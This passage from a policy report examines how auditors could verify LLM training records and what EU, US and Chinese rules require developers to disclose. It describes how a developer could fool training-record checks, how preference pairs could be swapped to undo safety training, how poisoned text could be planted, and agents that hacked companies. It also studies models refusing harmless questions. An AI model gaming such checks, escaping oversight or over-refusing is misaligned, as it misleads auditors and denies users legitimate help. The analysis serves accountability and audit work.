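(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

which leaves a 0.68 chance of catching at least one. The odds are much worse when fewer segments are false.

| Falsified segments (of 100) | Chance that 20 random checks include at least one |
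|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

Random checks of a training record can miss misreported post-training data, because post-training takes up very little of the record. This is a serious weakness for safety audits, since post-training can determine how a model refuses or flatters. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and 330 billion in its final round of SFT, so that round would fill about two of 100 equal segments. If the developer had misreported the data in both, a verifier who checked 20 segments at random would miss both almost two times in three.

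Sampling by stage fixes this. The verifier can rerun both SFT segments and choose the other 18 from the remaining 98. It then always checks the SFT, and its chance of catching a single false segment elsewhere falls only from 20% to 18%.

These odds assume that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small networks with up to 500,000 parameters. When they fabricated 10% of a run and checked ten segments, at most 35% of the fabricated runs should have passed, but 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were checked. But one partly fabricated segment passed because the verifier had to allow for large rounding differences. For that type of network, the permitted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

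A loose tolerance is especially risky in post-training. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred examples of bad advice were enough to misalign models, and a similar number hidden in a long segment might barely change the final weights. With deterministic training, the verifier could require an exact match.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe two ways to cheat that better arithmetic won't prevent. If a developer learns which segments the verifier will check before the developer has committed to the whole run, it can falsify the others. It could also submit honest segments from one run and release a model from another. To prevent this substitution, each segment's final weights must match the next segment's starting weights, and the last segment's final weights must match the released model.

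### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the hardest stage to rerun because the model generates its own training data. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover this stage, since their seed depends on data that doesn't yet exist when RL begins. An agent may also have searched the live web or used software whose response depended on timing, so a rerun could go differently even with identical weights.

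A verifier can check parts of a developer's account. If the developer recorded the model's attempts and their rewards, anyone with the right files can recompute the update to the weights. The verifier can also rerun the scoring program on the recorded answers. These checks require detailed logs, like those DeepSeek keeps, and the weights of any model that judged the answers. They would not show that a web page contained the recorded text, or that the developer kept every attempt.

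It is also hard to check whether the model wrote the recorded answers. Developers often generate attempts with one software system and train with another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two systems can give noticeably different probabilities for the same text, and presents a way to make them agree exactly. Hatta describes similar work by the SGLang and slime projects that made RL training fully reproducible. These methods address rounding differences but not changes to a website.

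Cryptography alone doesn't solve that problem either. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard idealized model, that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every calculation that relies on an outside source such as the web or human judgment. The proofs can cover these calculations if the source signs each of its answers. For example, a search service could sign the results it returns to an agent, but the developer would have to arrange this before training.

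### Data outside the record

None of these methods alone can show that a developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the possibility that a developer might train on a private dataset first and start the declared run from the resulting weights. Protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof could then confirm every declared step without detecting the earlier training. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this for a model trained from scratch, because it determines the starting weights.

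Liu and Sharma's system comes closest to a direct answer. It lets a verifier with access to the training data check whether a particular text was absent from the run, provided the verifier knows the starting weights and trusts the recording program. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a more intrusive approach, in which snapshots are logged during a developer's large training runs and the verifier demands a training record that accounts for each one. Snapshots from an undeclared run would then have no matching record.

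A model built on another developer's weights needs a record that also covers how those weights were trained. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, so an auditor could verify every step of Tülu 3's post-training and still learn nothing about the data used to train Llama 3.1.

Undisclosed data can also influence a model through the declared data. Someone who repeated OLMo 3's training and got exactly the same weights would confirm the Allen Institute's account, but would still not know what shaped the SFT responses that other models wrote.

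## What do laws and standards require?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to publish its post-training data, reward models or intermediate checkpoints. EU law comes closest by requiring a public summary of the data used at every stage of training and a fuller file that regulators can request. Many open-weight developers can avoid having to keep that file.

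### The EU's file for regulators

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading weights to a public repository as placing a model on the market, so the Act can apply to a Chinese or American developer that releases a model on Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the developer's four main duties: to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

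artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the minimum contents of the technical documentation. They include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer designed the model to optimize for, and how it obtained, selected and filtered the data. These items are broad enough to cover post-training. But the annex names alignment and fine-tuning only in a second list, for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵, the largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the line.

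Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends writing 400 words on the training process, 200 on the reasons for key decisions, and 300 on how the developer obtained its data, including how people labeled it and which models generated synthetic data. The form's sample answer covers post-training in one sentence, which describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data). The number of passes would help an auditor investigating sycophancy, but the raters' instructions would help more, and the form has no field for them.

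Regulators see the form only if they request it, and must keep it confidential. Companies building on the model receive some of the same information, such as the name of its base model and how the developer processed the data, but not the description of the training process. Independent safety auditors have no right to any of this information.

### The open-source exemption

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license doesn't have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act's reasoning is that such a release is already highly transparent if it includes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Yet the European Commission concedes that the release may reveal little about the data used to train or modify the model, so the public summary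 and copyright policy remain mandatory. The same concern seems to apply to the training process, which the summary doesn't cover.

The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A model does not qualify if its license bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate license. Meta's Llama licenses have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so those models should not qualify. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mozilla co-founder Baker (2026) recommends that an EU body check claims to the exemption against published criteria, to prevent developers from calling a model open just to avoid the rules.

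How a developer combines its models can also affect whether it has to write the documentation. If it merges several specialists, as the K2 Team did, the compute used to train them counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. If it distills them into one model, as DeepSeek did, the compute used to train the specialists doesn't count, but the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data for the new model does. Compute used to train reward models doesn't count either.

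Companies that fine-tune someone else's model rarely have these duties. Under the guidelines, they normally become responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. K2-Horizon's final round of SFT used about 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, so another company could probably have done that round without becoming responsible for the result. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Most of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face therefore probably need no EU summary, even if fine-tuning changed how they refuse requests or flatter users.

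### The public summary

The summary is the only one of these documents that is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from "all stages of the model training", including alignment and fine-tuning. But the Commission designed it largely for copyright holders and others with rights over the data, and its format leaves out much of the detail about post-training.

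One reason is that the developer reports the total amount of text only by ticking one of three boxes, the largest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 would fall in the same box, although DeepSeek-V4 was pretrained on more than twice as much data. The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the total was SFT data.

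A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Post-training datasets are almost always too small to meet this threshold. For example, if all of OLMo 2 32B's training data counted as public datasets, the threshold would be 138 billion tokens, about 86 times the size of all the model's post-training data combined. The developer could describe its SFT and preference datasets together in general terms without naming any of them.

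The rules on teacher models are more useful to auditors. A developer that generates synthetic data with another general-purpose model must name that model if it is on the market, and link to its summary if there is one. Under these rules, the K2 Team would have to name Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a reader could follow the links to what Moonshot and DeepSeek had disclosed. If the teacher isn't on the market, such as one of DeepSeek's internal specialists, the developer describes it instead.

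This chain has some gaps. A developer that downloads a public dataset of model-written answers reports it under public data. If the dataset is too small to name there, the teacher model may go unnamed too. The template doesn't cover models used only to clean or enrich data. It does cover feedback from another AI model during reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-V4 grades its own attempts, and it is unclear whether the template covers that. Developers describe human-labeled data briefly, in whatever way they choose. The template has no field for reward models, scoring rules or training settings.

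The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. An auditor who suspects that a developer has left out a dataset would still need a whistleblower or the methods for verifying training records.

### Enforcement in the EU

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. A few days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. The law firm Cooley explains that it delayed some rules for high-risk AI systems. It also widened the AI Office's supervision of systems whose developers made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission's updated text of Article 53 shows no changes.

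A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand information, evaluate a model or order corrective measures. Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and describes the approach before then as very cooperative.

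Compliance with the summary requirement has been poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that many developers had provided only sketchy information about their training data, or none. The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they complied with copyright rules. It did not name the companies, so the number of open-weight developers among them is unknown. Two fully open projects, Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, have published summaries using the EU template, but auditors of those models can already examine the data itself.

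DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 came out before August 2025, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives their developers until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries. They may also leave out information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they explain why. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have no grace period, so their summaries were due when the models entered the EU market.

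The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts its regulation and compliance team at 34 people and its AI safety team at 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This may be the best way to reduce serious risks, but it could leave smaller open-weight developers largely unchecked.

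OpenAI and Mistral have signed the Code of Practice, but Meta has refused. Meta must still comply with the law and show that it does in another way. According to the guidelines, companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information.

The most prominent cases so far concern what closed models did after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) leads with the Commission's questions to both companies about safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have been fined over a training summary.

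### The United States

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. It covers both free and paid systems and does not exempt open-source models. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model must also publish a summary, so the law covers many fine-tuned models that fall below the EU's one-third threshold.

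California's AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data with twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The developer doesn't have to name the model that wrote the synthetic data. For preference data, it might be enough to say that the labels record which of two answers a rater preferred. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general law against unfair competition.

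*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that the first disclosures have been vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labeled data and user data. That list would fit almost any large language model, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and it gives an auditor nothing to test. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

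California's other AI transparency law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires developers to describe post-training, so a developer could comply with both without disclosing what it rewarded its model for.

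No federal law appears to require training disclosures from open-weight developers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases without requiring such disclosures. The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill reintroduced that month, would let copyright holders subpoena training records to find out whether a developer used their work, but would give safety auditors no similar right.

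Soares reports that US lawmakers have also proposed requiring a way to shut down dangerous models, after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. No developer could shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, explicitly require companies to explain to regulators during an inspection the source, scale and types of their training data, how their algorithms work, and their labeling rules. The EU and US rules have no such explicit requirement. The labeling rules could include the instructions that told raters which answers to prefer.

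The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, not to research that stays out of public use. A developer that only publishes weights may not be covered, but DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order changes or suspend a service.

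Technical guidance from February 2024, which a national standard has since succeeded, set out what such an assessment involved. Developers had to write separate labeling rules for data that taught a model tasks and data that made it safer. They also had to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen training samples and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The guidance mainly covered politically sensitive, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content, so a sample full of flattery could have passed.

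Chinese authorities publish lists of approved services but not the files behind the approvals, and the developer of an open-weight model has no duty to include those files in the release. US government testers found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated far more of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English, and the files might help explain why.

### Contents without reasons

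Orr argues that more detailed versions of the California and EU summaries would still not make developers accountable, because listing what went into a dataset doesn't explain why it was included. For example, nobody outside the leading companies knows how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect, although research on crawlers suggests that they can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterward also tends to make improvised decisions look like a tidy process, so readers can't see that the developer had alternatives or challenge its choices.

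Auditors can test what is in a model's training data, but they usually can't test the developer's reasons for choosing it. Goodfire traced OLMo 2's harmful answers to particular preference pairs without knowing why anyone had chosen them. An explanation from the developer could not have replaced those pairs, and it might have been wrong or self-serving. EU law does cover reasons to some extent, since the Code of Practice's form has a field for them, but only regulators can see the answer.

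But this reply supports publishing the data itself, whereas the California and EU laws require only summaries. Orr's argument is also stronger for human judgments than for web text, because preference pairs alone don't show what the developer told the raters to prefer.

### Definitions of open source AI

Voluntary standards are more demanding. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The data information must include where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and where to get any data that is public or available from third parties. The code must include the settings used in training. A developer that calls its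 model open source without meeting these terms faces no penalty beyond criticism.

Critics disagree about whether a description of the training data is enough. According to Baker, one side believes that "open source" means little unless developers release all the data. The other side replies that copyright and privacy law often prevent this, so almost no model would qualify. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains a standard for technology that serves the public, requires all the data. Baker suggests that the EU use the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum for public funding and give more money to projects that release more.

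For safety audits, the stricter view is more convincing where the law permits publishing the data. A substantially equivalent model could have the same abilities but a different fault, and a description of OLMo 2's preference data would not have let Goodfire find the harmful pairs. A description is still valuable when a developer can't share the data. An auditor who knows the labeling procedure and the training settings could build similar data and test whether training on it produces the same behavior.

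The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation, including a model card and a data card. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and a research paper. A fully open release such as OLMo 3 fits this scheme well. But the framework has no separate component for a reward model or a verifier, so a developer could publish everything on the list and still omit the model that scored the answers during training.

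### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Companies use these lists, for example, to find which products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has profiles for models and datasets, and CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since version 1.5 in 2023.

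SPDX can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset or descends from another model. It also has fields for training settings, data preparation and known biases. CycloneDX has fields for a model card, a component's ancestors and the steps that produced the component. Both can include hashes that identify exact files. An auditor who found a fault in a teacher model or a dataset could search such records for other models that might have inherited it.

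These formats don't require anyone to fill in the fields they provide. A record that lists "preference data" with no link or hash would be valid but useless for an audit. Neither format has a dedicated field for a reward model, though a developer could list one as an ordinary component, with its own training data and the models it was derived from. For reinforcement learning, the developer could list the scoring program and the base model, but would have to explain in free text how they worked together.

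The table below compares these rules and standards. "Not specified" means that general wording might cover an item but doesn't name it.

| Instrument and audience | SFT data | Preference data | Reward models | RL recipe | Teachers | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary (everyone) | General description, names of large public datasets | General description | Not required | Not required | Names of those on the market | Not required |
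| EU technical documentation (regulators, on request) | Origin, amount and selection | Origin, amount and selection | Not specified | Main stages and design choices | Models that generated synthetic data | Not required |
| California AB 2013 (everyone) | High-level summary | High-level summary, with label types | Not required | Not required | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Not required |
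| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (everyone, with some reports to the state) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| China's Interim Measures (regulators) | Source, scale and type | Source, scale, type and labeling rules | Not specified | How the algorithm works | Not specified | Not required |
| Open Source AI Definition (everyone, voluntary) | Detailed account, with access to shareable data | The same, with labeling procedures | Not specified | Code and settings | Not specified | Encouraged |
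| Model Openness Framework, highest class (everyone, voluntary) | Dataset | Dataset | Not specified | Training code | Not specified | Encouraged |
| SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX (whoever receives the file, voluntary) | Optional entry | Optional entry | Optional, no dedicated field | Optional settings or steps | Optional entry | Optional entry |

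## Why do developers withhold training records?

Copyright and commercial secrecy explain much of why developers withhold information about their datasets, but little of why they withhold training stages, scoring rules or instructions to raters. Developers seem to have said little publicly about their reasons, so some of the explanations in this section are inferences from what they would risk by publishing.

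| Reason | Records it could explain withholding | Records it doesn't explain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Pretraining text, copied material in SFT data | Stages, scoring rules, settings | Lawsuits and researchers' accounts |
| Commercial secrecy | Data sources and mixtures, RL tasks, reward models | Facts that rivals already publish, such as the order of stages | A developer's court filing |
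| Other companies' terms of service | Names of teachers and model judges, and the text they wrote | Human preference data, scoring programs | The terms, plus inference |
| Privacy | User conversations, raters' identities | Instructions to raters, rubrics | Inference |
| Misuse | Harmful prompts, refusal examples, lists of sources | Test results before and after safety training | Inference |
| Labor | Datasets that need legal checks or cleaning | Short descriptions, logs that already exist | A court filing and an open-data project |

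### Copyright

Plaintiffs can use a developer's disclosures against it. In December 2021, Anthropic published a paper describing a dataset "most of which we sourced from the Pile" and containing 32% "internet books". The Pile was a public text collection that included Books3, a set of pirated books. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude* reports that authors who later sued the company cited the paper in their complaint. Pressure from rightsholders eventually forced the Pile offline, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

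In July 2026, a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in a suit against Anthropic by the novelist Andrea Bartz and other authors. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (AP, 2026). An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Under that ruling, a developer that bought its books would have much less to fear from disclosure than one that pirated them. But other courts could rule differently on training, so even a developer that bought its books might prefer to withhold its records.

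EleutherAI, the research group that created the Pile, writes in *The Common Pile v0.1* that lawsuits have barely changed which training data companies use but have drastically reduced what they disclose about it. Researchers at some companies told the group that lawsuits prevented them from releasing their work on data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that public-interest developers commonly give the same reason. EleutherAI advocates open data and doesn't name the researchers, but companies did disclose more about their pretraining data in 2020–2022 than they have since, which fits its account. But competition also grew over that time and could have had the same effect.

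One answer is to train only on text that the developer has the right to publish, though nobody has yet shown that such text alone is enough for a leading model. EleutherAI and its partners collected 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1 and 2 trillion tokens of it. These performed about as well as leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. In smaller tests, though, models trained on the collection did worse than models trained on FineWeb, a dataset filtered from a much larger pool of web pages. Qwen 3, which EleutherAI used as its state-of-the-art reference, had trained on 36 trillion tokens.

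Copyright risk is a poor explanation for why developers withhold the rest of the training record. For example, the K2 Team disclosed that its model received a reward of 0.25 for declining a question, which seems unlikely to help an author sue for copyright infringement.

### Commercial secrecy

xAI, which has released the weights of some of its Grok models, has made the fullest case for secrecy. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a court to block California's training data law, AB 2013. It claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. For example, it says most developers might get legal text from court websites, so one that also used a less obvious source, such as the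 Government Publishing Office, could gain an advantage.

In March 2026 the judge denied xAI's request to block the law, largely because xAI had argued in generalities. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026), and those summaries were general enough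 to reveal very little.

xAI's list of trade secrets doesn't include the stages of training or the design of rewards. The motion itself outlines how xAI trains its models: pretraining, then fine-tuning on smaller, better datasets, with tools such as reinforcement learning. A company could make the same argument about a reward model or a set of RL tasks, and for RL tasks it would probably be a good one. DeepSeek publishes its algorithms but credits its recent gains to tasks and environments, which a rival could start training on the day they came out. That is an inference from what DeepSeek publishes, not a reason it has given.

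NVIDIA, by contrast, published the weights, training data, recipes and RL environments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. But NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so it benefits when other companies train models. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that NVIDIA plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, while Chinese developers are building alternatives to its hardware. NVIDIA's openness therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot could publish their RL environments without much harm to their businesses.

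A company can keep its data secret and still disclose what it rewarded in training. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it kept the dataset private but said it had chosen not to directly supervise the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), so that researchers could monitor it for misuse and deception, as GeekWire reported. An auditor can use this disclosure to judge how far to trust the model's reasoning, but it is of little help to anyone trying to copy the dataset.

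### Other companies' terms of service

OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A developer that named GPT or Claude as a teacher might therefore be admitting to a breach of contract, even though distillation (training a model on another model's output) is not illegal in itself.

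In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model. If so, DeepSeek has reason to withhold records of which model graded answers for its training, as well as records of which model generated its training data. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its announcement doesn't include the account data behind the accusation.

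Admitting that a model was trained on an American model's outputs has since become riskier. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes fears that the United States would put such companies on a trade blacklist, though it had not done so by October. Safeguards against distillation have also helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company facing such safeguards has little reason to tell American developers which of their models it uses.

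Yet some Chinese researchers have disclosed which outside models they used to produce training data. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a larger Qwen model. Developers may disclose less about their flagship products than about the models in research papers.

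Terms of service also can't explain why a developer doesn't name a teacher model whose owner allows this use. IBM and the K2 Team both named their teacher models. But an auditor shouldn't treat a missing name as evidence that the developer breached the terms, because the developer might have left it out for commercial reasons or through carelessness.

### Privacy and misuse

Privacy is a good reason not to publish real conversations with users, who may mention their health, their employer or other people. It also justifies withholding anything that identifies a rater, but not the instructions the rater followed, which needn't contain personal information.

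Some developers remove personal information from their training data instead of withholding the data. The website of the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes techniques for doing this and for honoring website owners' requests to be left out, and the project still publishes its data, methods and alignment principles. Removing personal information is probably harder with chat logs than with web pages, because a long conversation can identify someone even if it doesn't include their name.

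Safety data could help people undo safety training. Someone with the preference pairs that taught a model to refuse could swap the preferred and rejected answers and train it to comply. Goodfire made models safer by swapping the answers in harmful pairs, so the reverse would probably work too. But the pairs would save an attacker little effort, because removing refusals from downloaded weights is already easy. Developers have a better reason to withhold a list of the dangerous documents that a filter removed, since the list could lead people to them.

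Publishing data sources could also help attackers poison later models by showing them where to plant text before the developer next collects data. This is a reason to withhold the addresses of sites the developer will revisit, but not the preference pairs from a finished training run.

EleutherAI, however, makes a good case that if companies warn that their models might contain knowledge of how to design weapons, auditors need to be able to check how they filtered such material out of the training data. In 2025, the group said that no company making such warnings had disclosed its filtering. Concerns about misuse also don't explain why DeepSeek left out R1's risk scores from before and after safety training, since the scores wouldn't reveal how to reverse that training.

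### The work of documentation

Preparing data for release can take years. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years on their collection, partly because automatic tools were too unreliable at identifying licenses for anything but code. A work can be in the public domain in one country but not another, and sometimes its status can't be definitively proved. xAI told the court that to comply with AB 2013 it would have to find and summarize the data for every model it had released since 2022.

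Describing a training run takes much less work than clearing its data for publication. Developers also already keep many of the records, such as DeepSeek's logs of its agents' commands.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that developers withhold some information without a strong reason. The index's team scored companies on public information in 2023, then asked them for reports the next year. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. If copyright or secrecy had been the obstacle, a request would probably not have been enough. But scores fell in 2025. Because they also varied widely that year, Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, not pressures common to the industry. The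 top three companies all focused on business customers, who may demand more documentation than consumers do.

### The cost of openness

Publishing a training record doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make that model less capable. But a developer can end up with a less capable model if it trains only on data it is allowed to publish, and it can lose its lead if rivals use what it publishes. The available benchmarks can't separate these effects, but they show how well a relatively open model can perform. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), except for the closed model's score, which comes from The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

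| Model | What the developer released | Intelligence Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Access only | 61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Weights | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Weights, data, recipes, RL environments | 47.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Weights | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Weights | 33.3 |

Nemotron did better than the other two American open-weight models, whose developers had disclosed less, but it is much larger than either. It isn't quite fully open, because NVIDIA releases much of the Nemotron data but not all of it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). These scores also predate Kimi K3 and K2-Horizon. According to Mozilla, by September the four highest-scoring models on the index were closed and the next four were open-weight, with the best open-weight model three points behind the leader.

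The most open models are relatively small. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Apertus 70B at 89 out of 100. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with top open models of the same size. The Allen Institute, which developed Olmo, and the Swiss universities that developed Apertus don't depend on selling access to a leading model, so they have less to lose if a competitor copies their methods.

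### Access without publication

A developer could show its records to some outsiders without publishing them. Regulators in the EU and China can already demand certain records. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the state omits them from its own reports. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that may also undercut transparency. None of these arrangements gives independent auditors access.

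Courts offer a more useful precedent. xAI argues that its data deserves protection by citing a 2024 order that protected OpenAI's training data in a copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Such orders generally let the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material but not share it. Safety researchers could work under a similar agreement. IBM has given an auditing firm direct access to its training data, and in Anthropic's hidden-objectives experiment, three teams searched the training data of a model built for the test. But no developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have let independent safety researchers inspect its post-training data.

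Another option is a search tool that lets people query a dataset without downloading it. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website has one for the list of works in the Bartz case, so an author can look up a book. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require such a tool, according to Popular AI. A safety audit would need more than word matching. An auditor could instead send the developer a probe that scores examples for a trait and get back the number of high-scoring examples, but would have to trust the developer to run it on the right data.

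Developers could also publish records after a delay. None seems to have committed to a schedule, although Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test its safeguards. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times, so a one-year delay would keep its RL tasks secret for about two generations. The records would still be useful after that, because people keep using old open-weight models. But a delay would do less to reduce copyright risk, since the books would still be under copyright.

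Finally, a developer could publish a summary and let an auditor check it against a random sample of the training records. The closest precedent is China's 2024 guidance, under which developers inspected their own samples. If 1% of preference pairs reward flattery, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one pair in 10,000 does, even a sample of 4,000, the minimum in the Chinese guidance, has about a two-in-three chance of missing them all.

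## What should a training record contain?

Auditors can trace most post-training behavior with a fairly short record: an ordered list of stages, a checkpoint from the end of each, and a precise account of the data and scores used during each stage. Several groups have proposed formats for documenting datasets, rewards or a model's ancestry, but none covers all three items. Most were designed around the needs of data buyers, lawyers or engineers, which differ somewhat from those of auditors.

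### Five audit questions

Suppose a model refuses harmless chemistry questions. To find out where it learned this, an auditor needs checkpoints from before and after each training stage, which show when the refusals appeared. The auditor also needs records specific to the stage. For SFT, these are the examples containing refusals and the name of the person or model that wrote them. For preference training, they are both answers in each pair and the raters' instructions about refusing. For RL, they are the score for declining and the share of questions the model could already answer, because a model that usually fails can score higher by declining than by answering.

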